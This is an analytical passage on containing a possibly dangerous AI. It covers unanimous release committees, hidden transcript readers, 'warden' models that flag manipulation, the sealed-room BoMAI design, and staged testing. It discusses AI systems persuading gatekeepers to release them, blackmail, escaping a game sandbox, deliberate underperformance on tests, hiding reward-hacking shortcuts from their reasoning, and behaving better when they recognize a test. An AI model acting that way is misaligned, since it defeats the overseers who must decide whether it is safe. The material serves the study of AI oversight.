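Suppose three people must all agree to release the AI, and each has a 0.1 chance of wrongly agreeing. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three wrongly agree is 0.1³, or 0.001. But the same AI is trying to persuade all three, and they probably have similar training, similar opinions and the same employer. If whatever persuades one of them also persuades the other two, the chance is still 0.1, the same as with a single gatekeeper.

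Most committees would fall somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 0.01 chance that the AI finds an argument that works on everyone. Each member's total chance of failure is still 0.1 if, when there is no such argument, they fail for reasons of their own about 9.1 percent of the time. The chance of release is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 0.011.

Only a tenth of each member's failures are shared, but release is about eleven times as likely as it would be if failures were independent. The same method gives the other values below.

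| Share of each member's failures common to all three | Chance of wrongful release |
|---|---|
| None | 0.001 |
| One tenth | 0.011 |
| Half | 0.050 |
| All | 0.100 |

Adding members could bring the second figure below 0.01 only if at least one of them would resist the shared argument. A laboratory should therefore prefer a fourth member who disagrees with the other three about AI to one who is merely as careful as they are.

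A committee that must be unanimous will also refuse some releases it should approve. If each member has a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing, again independently, at least one will do so 27 percent of the time. Letting two of the three decide would cut the chance of wrongful refusal to 2.8 percent, but raise the chance of wrongful release from 0.1 percent to 2.8 percent. For a dangerous AI, unanimity is probably the better rule, because a committee can reconsider a refusal later but may not be able to undo a release.

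The risk is much higher if any one member of a large group can release the AI. If each of 100 people independently has a 1 percent chance of releasing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. In this case, shared weaknesses lower the risk. If all 100 would fail in exactly the same circumstances, the chance of release would be only 1 percent.

Requiring any two of the 100 to act together would lower the 63 percent to about 26 percent, which is still far too high. Limiting access to three people and requiring all three to agree would lower it to one in a million, if their failures were independent. Before designing a committee, a laboratory should therefore count everyone who could release the AI in practice, because a committee offers little protection if thirty system administrators can each copy the model.

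### Hidden readers and planned breaks

A laboratory can also give a veto over release to someone who reads the transcripts but has no other contact with the AI or the talker. This reader never replies to the AI, so it can't find out what she cares about or whether an argument has worked on her. Tuxedage prepared his arguments around what he knew of SoundLogic, and he would have known little about such a reader. The laboratory can probably keep her identity secret, but an AI that has read about boxing would expect a reader and could write with one in mind.

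Several readers can divide the work. One might look only for false statements, while another follows a single line of argument and holds up any release until somebody has answered it. Each reader is one more person the AI can influence, so readers should be able to block a release but not authorize one. Even a reader whom the AI fully persuades then can't open the box, although she could still carry a message outside.

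Planned breaks give the gatekeeper time to think, which Tuxedage tried to prevent by sending his arguments quickly. The laboratory can also require a delay between the decision to release the AI and the release itself, and keep the gatekeeper from talking to the AI during that time. The right length for the delay is unclear. In the debating experiments, the AI's effect mostly faded within months, but that is little evidence of how much it would fade in a day or a week. SoundLogic's change of mind lasted quite a while, so he might have opened a real box even after a night's sleep. A delay of several months would be safer, but if the AI turned out to be benign, people who needed its medicines would have waited unnecessarily.

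### Turchin's layers

Turchin fits measures like these into a larger scheme, which he modeled on nuclear power stations. His first level of defense is an AI whose design makes it safe. The second is catching the AI at the moment it turns against its operators, the third is the box, and the fourth is stopping an AI that has already escaped. The rules for staff, which belong to the second level, protect the operators' personal information, delay messages, put a supervisor over each operator and call for shutting the AI down if it tries to manipulate anyone into releasing it. A simpler AI watches the operators for drowsiness, changes in their emotions and attempts to reach forbidden data.

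He compares the operators to airline pilots, who he says typically make several mistakes an hour. Accidents happen only about once in a million flights, because a second pilot and other safeguards catch the mistakes. But pilots don't have an opponent looking for the mistake that all the safeguards will miss.

Turchin's arithmetic has the same weakness. Four independent layers that each have a 0.1 chance of failing have a 0.0001 chance of all failing. Even thirty poor measures that each fail 90 percent of the time would all fail together only about 4 percent of the time (0.9³⁰). He acknowledges that Yudkowsky, in a discussion of cryonics, has objected to multiplying many small probabilities like this. He suggests that one possible reason for the objection is that a powerful enough agent could get through every stage or find a way around them all. Layers can fail together even without an opponent.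 At Fukushima, the meltdown also affected the pools of spent fuel because they were inside the reactor building.

Turchin thinks that many layers of containment could hold an AI of about human level, but probably not a superintelligence, and that any containment will fail if it is used for long enough. He therefore recommends using the AI as few times as possible. If each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, 1,000 uses have about a 10 percent chance of causing at least one.

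He also warns that an elaborate box may encourage its owners to run more dangerous experiments, since people tend to take more risks when they feel protected. A committee could make its members less careful in a similar way. Each might skim the transcripts on the assumption that the other two have read them closely.

### A second AI that warns the gatekeeper

Another AI could read the conversation as it happens and advise the gatekeeper. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain et al., 2026) tested this with 120 people, who each made four decisions while talking to Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They chose a job candidate, an investment fund and a business plan, and decided which files to let a coding assistant use. In two of the conversations, the model had a hidden goal, such as getting them to hire the weaker candidate. Some participants also had a "warden", the older and weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash, which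 sent them private warnings when it detected manipulation. The warden couldn't block or change the other model's messages.

The manipulative model achieved its goal 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent of the time with one. The warden also made people suspicious of honest advice. When the model had no hidden goal, the share of people who made the right decision was 8.6 percentage points lower with a warden. In the hiring task, for example, the warden sometimes wrongly flagged an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the user.

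The choice about files is the closest to a gatekeeper's, because the participant had to decide how much access to give an AI. A coding assistant was helping set up a website. In the manipulative version, it tried to get permission to read and change everything in the user's home directory, where people keep their personal files. The warden cut the assistant's success rate by 39 percentage points.

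In the honest version, the warden made people less willing to open a folder that the assistant had a good reason to see. They usually offered something narrower, such as uploading particular files or pasting in the text, rather than refusing outright. A good gatekeeper would often do the same, so some of the measured drop in willingness may be good judgment.

The participants hadn't trained for the task or promised to refuse anything, so a professional gatekeeper might do better. But a professional might also face a far more capable AI, and the manipulator in this study succeeded three times in ten even with a warden.

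Wachowiak and colleagues also ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations in which language models played the users. In one scenario, which they did not test with people, a boxed AI asked its safety operator for unrestricted internet access. Across all 14 scenarios, wardens reduced the manipulator's success rate from 34.7 to 12.3 percent. Wardens no more capable than the simulated user did almost as well as wardens that matched the manipulator, holding its success rate to 13.5 percent compared with 10.8 percent. The simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than real people did, so these figures are better for comparing wardens than for predicting how a gatekeeper would behave.

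### Who vouches for the adviser

Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 on average, which is a problem if the warden doesn't deserve it. If the same developer trained the warden and the boxed AI in similar ways, both might have the same bad aims, and the warden could keep quiet when a warning is needed. A boxed AI could also try to deceive an honest warden, since the warden reads everything it writes. The study didn't test either possibility. Wachowiak and colleagues add that a warden may be biased, and more suspicious of some values or groups than of others.

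The success of the weak wardens suggests that a laboratory could partly solve this problem by using an older model from another developer as the warden. Such a model would be less able to carry out a plan of its own, and people would already know it well. Staff could test it on recorded conversations in which they knew who was manipulating whom. This would show how well it detects manipulation that people can recognize, but not how it would handle a kind they had never seen.

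Restricting the warden to a fixed warning would also limit the harm it could do, because it would have almost no room to persuade anyone. But in the simulations, the manipulator's success rate was 23 points lower when the warden could explain its concerns than when it could only say that there was a risk. Much of the protection comes from the explanation, and a hostile warden could use the freedom to explain to mislead the gatekeeper.

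### Sealing the operator in with the AI

The safeguards so far try to keep the AI from influencing people. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an AI that would have no incentive to influence anyone outside the room. This AI, called boxed myopic AI or BoMAI, is a reinforcement learner, meaning that it chooses its actions to earn as much reward as possible. A sufficiently capable ordinary reinforcement learner could earn the most by taking control of the world and giving itself the maximum reward from then on. BoMAI is "myopic" because it works in episodes and tries to maximize only its reward in the current one.

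An operator enters a sealed room containing the computer and starts an episode, which locks the door. At each step the AI prints some text, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. He can press a button to leave at any time, but the button ends the episode before the door opens, and the AI gets zero for every remaining step. If an episode has 20 steps and the AI talks him into leaving after 12, it loses up to 8 points. Anything he does for the AI outside comes too late to increase its reward for that episode.

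The safety of the setup therefore doesn't depend on the operator resisting the AI's persuasion. Cohen and colleagues write that "Having a human in the loop is not a safety measure". The operator is there because a program can't yet judge whether, for example, a research proposal is promising. The AI may well persuade him to give it more reward than it deserves, but he can do so without leaving the room.

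The design does require a room that no information can leave. Cohen and colleagues propose a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum around the glass and another between the concrete walls. The operator types by blocking laser beams, without touching the computer. If air leaks into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows everything up, killing the operator, though Cohen and colleagues consider his job much safer than a coal miner's or an astronaut's.

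### The theorem

Influence outside the room can't earn the AI anything, but that only helps if the AI believes it. BoMAI learns a model of the world from experience and plans with whichever model it currently finds most probable. Its reward might be the number the operator types in one model and the number in the computer's memory in another, where somebody could change it after the operator leaves. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the evidence equally well, but an AI that believed the second might trick the operator into having the number changed.

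Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalizing memory. If a model needs ℓ cells of memory to predict what happens during an episode, its initial probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, a model that needs three extra cells starts out a thousand times less probable. A model can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen during the episode and working out what happened there afterward, when memory use isn't penalized. An AI that plans with such a model has no incentive to change the outside world during the episode.

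They call a model benign if the rewards it predicts don't depend on anything outside the room that the AI's actions in that episode bring about. The main safety result is

lim β→0 P[there is an episode i₀ such that ν̂⁽ⁱ⁾ is benign for every i > i₀] = 1,

where ν̂⁽ⁱ⁾ is the model the AI finds most probable at the start of episode i. In words, designers who make the memory penalty severe enough can get as close as they like to certainty that, from some episode on, the AI will always plan with a benign model.

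The proof has three steps. With enough experience, the AI's favorite model becomes very accurate. With a severe enough penalty, that model also eventually needs no more memory than the true one. By assumption, any accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one, so the AI's favorite must be benign.

A separate theorem covers usefulness. In some episodes the AI asks a human mentor to choose its actions, most often when it expects to learn a lot from this. In the long run the AI earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the chance that it asks for help in any episode falls to zero.

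### What the theorem assumes

The AI must give some initial probability to the true model of its environment, which means considering models detailed enough to describe the whole world. No real computer could do this, and Cohen and colleagues call the design "wildly intractable". They compare it to minimax, a simple theoretical rule for games like chess that existed long before programs could play them well.

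The assumption about memory is more doubtful, though it seems reasonable that describing a room and its surroundings takes more memory than describing the room alone. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, looked for evidence in ten standard tasks for reinforcement learners. The AIs that did well on tasks with more variables generally had larger neural networks, from 8 units wide on a task with three variables to 1,600 on one with 24. But another task with 24 variables needed only 400, so the number of variables isn't all that matters. A better test would compare a task with the same task plus some surroundings, but they hadn't found any data on that. They present their result only as a sign that the assumption is testable.

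The theorem also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. Like the case for the counterfactual oracle, it depends on the AI having no goal except its reward, in this case the reward for the current episode.

### Objections to boxed myopic AI

The guarantee begins at episode i₀, and nobody knows when that is. Before then, the AI might plan with a dangerous model. Cohen and colleagues reply informally that the AI should learn very early that opening the door ends its reward, especially if the mentor demonstrates this. They expect it to take much longer to learn enough about the outside world, which it never sees, to make detailed plans there. This is plausible for an AI that starts out knowing nothing, but much less so for a language model, which has already been trained on a great deal of text about the outside world.

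The AI also has a reason to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano won $20 for a comment on the difference between convincing and correct answers, according to the forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. Cohen and colleagues don't consider such deception dangerous, because people can learn from each failure. If a proposal turns out to be wrong, a better-informed team can go in with the next one and ask for the best argument against it. But some failures, such as the release of a dangerous virus, leave nobody able to try again. The AI wouldn't be trying to cause a pandemic, but causing one wouldn't reduce its reward.

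Cohen and colleagues worry more about blackmail. The AI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward, and it would have no reason to cancel the threat afterward. They answer that the AI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after he left. This would work if he knew which of his actions mattered. But he couldn't use the AI's answers if he did nothing at all, so he would have to decide which were safe to act on, as Alice did.

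The largest prize on the forum post's list, $120, went to Wei Dai for an objection about simulated aliens. A short computer program might simulate a universe in which intelligent beings evolve and predict BoMAI's observations. These aliens could predict accurately until BoMAI adopted the program as its model, then change their predictions to steer its actions. The memory penalty may help, because simulating a universe can take an enormous amount of memory even when the program is short. But the theorem assumes that such models need more memory than the true model and doesn't prove it.

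### Rewarding the AI for what the operator learns

Cohen and colleagues later suggested two ways to get answers that are correct as well as convincing. In one, two AIs in the room argue opposite sides of a question, and the operator judges. Each is rewarded for winning, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Both lose if the door opens before the debate ends, so neither can gain by sending the operator out to rig the result.

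The other rewards the AI for improving the operator's predictions. At the end of an episode, he reads a description of an event and states a probability, c, that it will happen. The AI's score is log c if the event happens and log(1 − c) if it doesn't. For an event that happens, the AI scores about −0.69 if he said 0.5, and about −0.22 if it taught him enough to say 0.8. Without the box, this AI would have a reason to seize power and replace him with a better forecaster. Even with the box, it has a reason to inform him only about the kinds of event in the test, so if the test covers only the weather, it gains nothing by telling him the truth about a vaccine.

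## Testing an AI before relying on conversation with it

A laboratory that had to seal its operators in a concrete room, or put every answer before a committee, would want to know whether its AI required such precautions. It could test the AI first, but the testers would have to observe the AI or talk to it before they knew whether that was safe. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) wrote in *The AGI Containment Problem* that the tests that would show whether testing is safe are "not necessarily safe themselves".

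Their example involves no conversation. Suppose developers train an AI to get the highest possible score in Super Mario Brothers. Human players have found bugs in a similar game that let them run their own code inside it. An AI could use such a bug to set its score to the largest number the score field can hold, 2³¹ − 1, or about 2.1 billion. If the software that reads the score can store larger numbers, the AI could score even higher by breaking into the computer that runs the game. It would then have escaped two restricted environments, earning a far higher score each time. It would be running on some sort of server, where it might discover the internet and other games of Mario with low scores.

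A test can also affect people who never agreed to take part. According to the Chinese news report *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (凤凰网, 2026), AI agents in a safety test of Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached a real organization's website and sent its staff deceptive messages.

The testers may learn little despite taking these risks. Babcock and colleagues expect that an AI that knows it is being tested will want to pass, even if it lacks the property being tested. An AI that wants to be released would then behave as well during a few hours of testing as one that doesn't.

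### Restricting contact as capability rises

Some tests expose people to an AI less than conversation does, so testing an AI before talking to it is less circular than it seems. For example, a program can score the AI's answers to a thousand math problems without anyone reading them, and a score gives the AI very little room to influence anyone.

Babcock and colleagues proposed restricting contact with an AI more tightly the more intelligent it is. People may talk to a weak AI, but past some level of intelligence, nobody should have a two-way conversation with an AI they don't trust. At a higher level still, developers should handle even log files and performance figures "with great care". Programmers look for faults by reading logs, which record what a program did, so an AI that can influence a log can use it to send them messages.

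The container that Babcock and colleagues describe is supposed to make the lower degrees of contact trustworthy. The AI must not control its own logs, so that a programmer who inspects it sees the computation it actually performed. Developers must be able to rerun a test and get the same result, and restore the hardware completely afterward. Separate tests must not be able to exchange information. In 2016 no available software met all these requirements, though they thought developers could build such a container mostly from existing parts.

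The policy is incomplete because developers must estimate the AI's capability before choosing how much contact to allow, and Babcock and colleagues leave that estimate to them. They also warn that the first human-level AI may surprise its developers, because it may have been designed for a narrower range of tasks. The developers would then be talking to it under rules meant for a much weaker system.

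Developers could start with the strictest limits on contact and relax them as test results come in. If they have overestimated the AI, they lose only some time. But this works badly if the AI can underperform on purpose. Suppose one new model in ten is capable enough to make conversation dangerous. A test catches 95 percent of these models when they do their best, and it never flags a safe one. A model that passes then has about a 0.6 percent chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models deliberately do badly enough to pass, the chance is 5.5 percent, nearly ten times as high.

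Developers can get some evidence of a new model's capability without interacting with it, because they know how much computing power they used to train it and how earlier models turned out. This evidence is enough to choose a cautious starting point, but it can't rule out a surprise.

### Inspecting the program without running it

Testers could avoid the circle if they could tell from an AI's program alone whether it was dangerous. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues proved in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that no general method can do this. They imagine a procedure, Harm(R, D), that would take any program R and any input D and correctly determine, in finite time, whether running R on D will harm humans.

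Their proof uses the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do this for every program and input. If one existed, somebody could write a program that used it to predict whether the program itself would stop and then did the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

The step from halting to harm is short.

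1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and, if that ever finishes, carries out some act known to harm humans.
3. The new program harms humans if and only if T stops on I.
4. Applying Harm to the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops. No procedure can reveal this for every T and I, so Harm can't exist.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example that doesn't need an arbitrary T. A program goes through the even numbers looking for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. It passed tests lasting from ten steps to a million. But the program is harmless exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying it as safe would require proving the conjecture, which nobody has done.

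Pérez-Acle also shows that an observer who watches long enough will catch every program that ever opens the safe, because the opening happens at some definite step. But no amount of watching can establish that a program never will. For leaks, the subject of Lampson's confinement problem, watching can fail to confirm a leak as well as to rule one out. Suppose two copies of a program receive different secrets, and one publishes a number while the other stays silent. The program may have leaked its secret, or the silent copy may be about to publish the same number.

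### What the proof leaves possible

Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping a program when there is reason to predict that it will harm humans and allowing it otherwise. The requirement to allow other programs matters because anyone can avoid running a harmful program by refusing to run any at all, which is consistent with the proof. The proof rules out a method that blocks all the dangerous programs and none of the safe ones.

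A laboratory doesn't need such a method, because it has only one AI to judge and can refuse to run it if in doubt. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that full control of advanced AI is impossible, but accepts that people can verify a simple program for playing tic-tac-toe. Pérez-Acle likewise shows that a gatekeeper can work from a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, he found that the difficulty comes from programs built to defeat the checker and rarely from ordinary ones. This is less reassuring for programs written by a hostile AI, which might build them for that purpose.

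Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, stress that the proof concerns arbitrary programs. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations for each input and then stops, so the halting problem doesn't arise. If the input has L bits, a checker could try all 2ᴸ inputs and see whether each output is acceptable, but this takes too long even for short inputs. At eight bits per character, there are 2⁸⁰ possible ten-character messages, and a checker that tried a billion per second would need about 38 million years.

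An AI agent feeds a network's output back in as input, possibly forever, so the halting problem arises again. Melo and colleagues propose building agents that must stop after a set number of steps. They also suggest a filter that replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless standard one. Filtering is much faster than checking every possible output in advance, but someone still has to write the program that judges what is acceptable, which they call the main difficulty.

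Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods might make the error rate very small, though never zero, and that engineers already verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. They doubt that this helps with a superintelligence, which would have to take in the state of the whole world to work on problems like epidemics and poverty. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that no verifier of advanced AI can be at once error-free, complete and fast enough to use. A cautious laboratory would give up completeness, so it would sometimes have to reject a safe AI because it couldn't prove that the AI was safe. That would be expensive but not dangerous.

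For a boxed AI, it would be tempting but wrong to blame computability for most of the trouble.

 

The larger obstacle is that nobody can specify Harm. Whether a message does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next, so the procedure would have to predict Alice's behavior as well as the AI's.

Developers can specify what a box should do much more exactly than what an AI should do, so they could verify the box and leave the AI unverified. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes a proof that assumes the AI could produce any output of the permitted type. If the software around the AI handles every such output safely, the guarantee holds however clever or hostile the AI is. It still depends on the assumption that the events in the proof's model match the real effects of the running system. When the permitted output is text for a person to read, the proof can show that the AI has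 no way to escape except by influencing the reader, but it doesn't rule out persuasive lies.

### Testing weaker versions first

Developers can also talk to weaker versions of an AI, whose attempts at persuasion people can presumably resist, and extrapolate from the results to the strong one. The weaker versions may be smaller models of the same design or copies saved earlier in training. This approach resembles Chalmers's plan to study systems near human level before anything more intelligent exists.

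Extrapolation works best for abilities that change smoothly. If four versions, each twice the size of the last, persuade 10, 12, 14 and 16 percent of volunteers, about 18 percent is a reasonable guess for the next one. But a new training method could make the forecast wrong, because AISI found that training a model on successful persuasion mattered more than making it larger.

An AI's aims are harder to extrapolate than its abilities. Suppose testers catch four versions of a model, from smallest to largest, seeking more access in 8, 6, 3 and 1 of every 100 trials. The larger versions may have better aims, or they may be better at recognizing when someone is watching. Either explanation would fit these results, but the two imply opposite behavior once the testers stop looking. To tell them apart, the testers would need to measure separately how well each version can hide what it is doing.

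Testers can also extrapolate only what they think to measure. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the test for it didn't exist yet.

### Measuring manipulation

A laboratory could measure the danger directly by testing how well its model manipulates people. Google does some of this under its Frontier Safety Framework, which it describes as a set of protocols for severe risks from powerful models. The framework uses thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter on harmful manipulation that covers threat models, an assessment against the Critical Capability Level and independent external testing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published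 in July 2025, also lists harmful manipulation as a risk to assess, along with loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

These tests address a somewhat different danger from the one the gatekeeper faces. Google puts manipulation under misuse, in which a person uses the model to manipulate others. The report treats loss of control in a separate chapter. An AI that manipulates its own operators to get out of a box involves both, and a laboratory could assess each carefully without testing them together.

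Still, the tests have an advantage for containment, because the volunteers can't release the AI. In Google DeepMind's study of manipulative tactics, the worst Gemini could do to most participants was talk them into choosing a poor investment or food supplement. It therefore makes sense to measure a new model's persuasiveness on people with no access to its weights before letting it talk to engineers who can copy them. But the volunteers need protection too, and a study with thousands of them gives an AI far more human contact than a single gatekeeper would.

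A high score is a good reason to restrict conversation, but a low score is a weaker reason to allow it, because the model may not have shown all it can do. Testers may simply have given it poor instructions. Anthropic admitted in its 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models that it lacked high confidence that it had drawn out the abilities it was testing. The model may also be deliberately underperforming. Google's report has a section on test awareness and deliberate underperformance in its chapter on chemical and biological weapons, but no separate section in its chapter on manipulation, where a model that was good at deception would have the best chance of faking a poor result.

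### What a model writes about itself

The simplest test is to ask the AI what it wants. Its answer is evidence only if safe and dangerous AIs would tend to answer differently. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an AI is dangerous, and that a safe AI would deny being dangerous 99 percent of the time and a dangerous one 95 percent. After a denial, the chance that the AI is dangerous falls only to 9.6 percent, so a denial should do little to reassure the tester. The question may still be worth asking, because a confession would raise the chance to about 36 percent.

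Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers hoped this reasoning would be more candid than the answer. Google found one way that training can stop it from being candid. Developers train models by rewarding good results, and a model sometimes finds a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task properly. For example, it might write a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected answers. In one small training run, a penalty for such shortcuts also affected the reasoning the model wrote.

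Cheng quotes the results from Google's safety report. During training, words related to shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

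Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving while it was probably getting worse. If the features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the model took about four times as many silent ones at the end of the run as at the start. It didn't need to plan to deceive anyone, because the training favored solutions whose reasoning left the shortcut out. This was one run, and Google did not use it in any product, but it shows how easily developers can train away the evidence of a fault without fixing the fault. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives it as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

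A model might also be sincere but mistaken. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company publishes research on the internals of language models, includes evidence from 2025 that models can introspect to some extent. Better introspection would make an honest model's reports more accurate, but it wouldn't make a dishonest model report what it found.

### Reading internal activity

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is doing from the numbers inside it. If their methods worked well enough, testers could look for a plan to deceive them without talking to the AI, though they would still have to run it.

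Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, sometimes remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found patterns of internal activity connected with recognizing a test and suppressed them, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. This suggests, more directly than an interview could, that its good results had depended partly on knowing it was in a test. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, discusses this study in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as one of those that influenced his team's approach.

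The same question applies to other reassuring results. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The value of the sabotage result depends on whether Argon took the temptation to be real.

Nobody can yet read a whole model in this way. Anthropic writes of modern large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Tools that translate some of a model's internal activity into text might still help testers monitor it. But testers shouldn't make such a tool their main defense until they know how often it misses a plan to deceive them.

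Even reliable tools would differ in how much contact with the AI they involve. A detector may report only a number between 0 and 1, while a tool that translates the AI's activity into sentences gives a person text to read. If the AI can affect its own internal activity, it may be able to affect those sentences, and the translation becomes one of the logs that Babcock and colleagues would handle with great care.

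Google's training run is a warning here too. If developers adjust a model until the detector stops flagging it, they might remove the pattern the detector looks for but leave the bad behavior. They can reduce this risk by keeping some detectors out of training and using them only for the final check.

### Before staff start using a new model

A laboratory's employees are usually among the first people to use a new model. Some of them can change its code or access its weights, and many want to use it in their work. Google's report finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research, though people remain involved, so an employee may give a new model access to company systems on the first day of using it. Any check meant to protect employees has to happen before then.

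Anthropic's pilot report shows what such a check might include. It argues in part that the models were weak at deception in complex tasks and lacked consistent dangerous goals. One of the tests behind the first claim, SHADE-Arena, gives a model an ordinary job and a secret harmful one, and measures whether it can do both without a monitor noticing. The second claim rests mainly on an alignment audit, a broad search for bad behavior. For each claim, the report assesses whether deception by the model could have significantly distorted the findings.

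Anthropic's answer draws partly on trials with "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately given a fault. If auditors find the fault in 18 out of 20 models without knowing beforehand what it is, the laboratory has some idea of how good the audit is. There are few other ways to check an audit. These trials can't show how the auditors would do against a fault that nobody thought to plant, or against a model much better at hiding one.

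Simulations allow a laboratory to look for bad behavior before a model deals with real colleagues. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran them on models from six developers, including its own Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers looked for models that carried out harmful requests or acted against people's wishes for reasons of their own. The employees a model deceives and the bank accounts it empties in a simulation are not real. Somebody has to study the results, but another program can review them first and pass on only a score.

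A laboratory could therefore increase contact in stages. It would start with automated tests, with nobody reading the model's words. Next, a few people without access to the weights would read samples, and then a few more would hold conversations, before the model became available to everyone. At each stage, the people at risk would have little power to release the model, and the laboratory would have some evidence from the stage before. That evidence is weakest for an AI that behaves well until it reaches people who could release it.

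Ordinary use by staff also tests the model, probably more realistically than any simulation, because the work is real and lasts for weeks. But if a fault first appears in the third week, the model will already have been in contact with the people who built it for two weeks.
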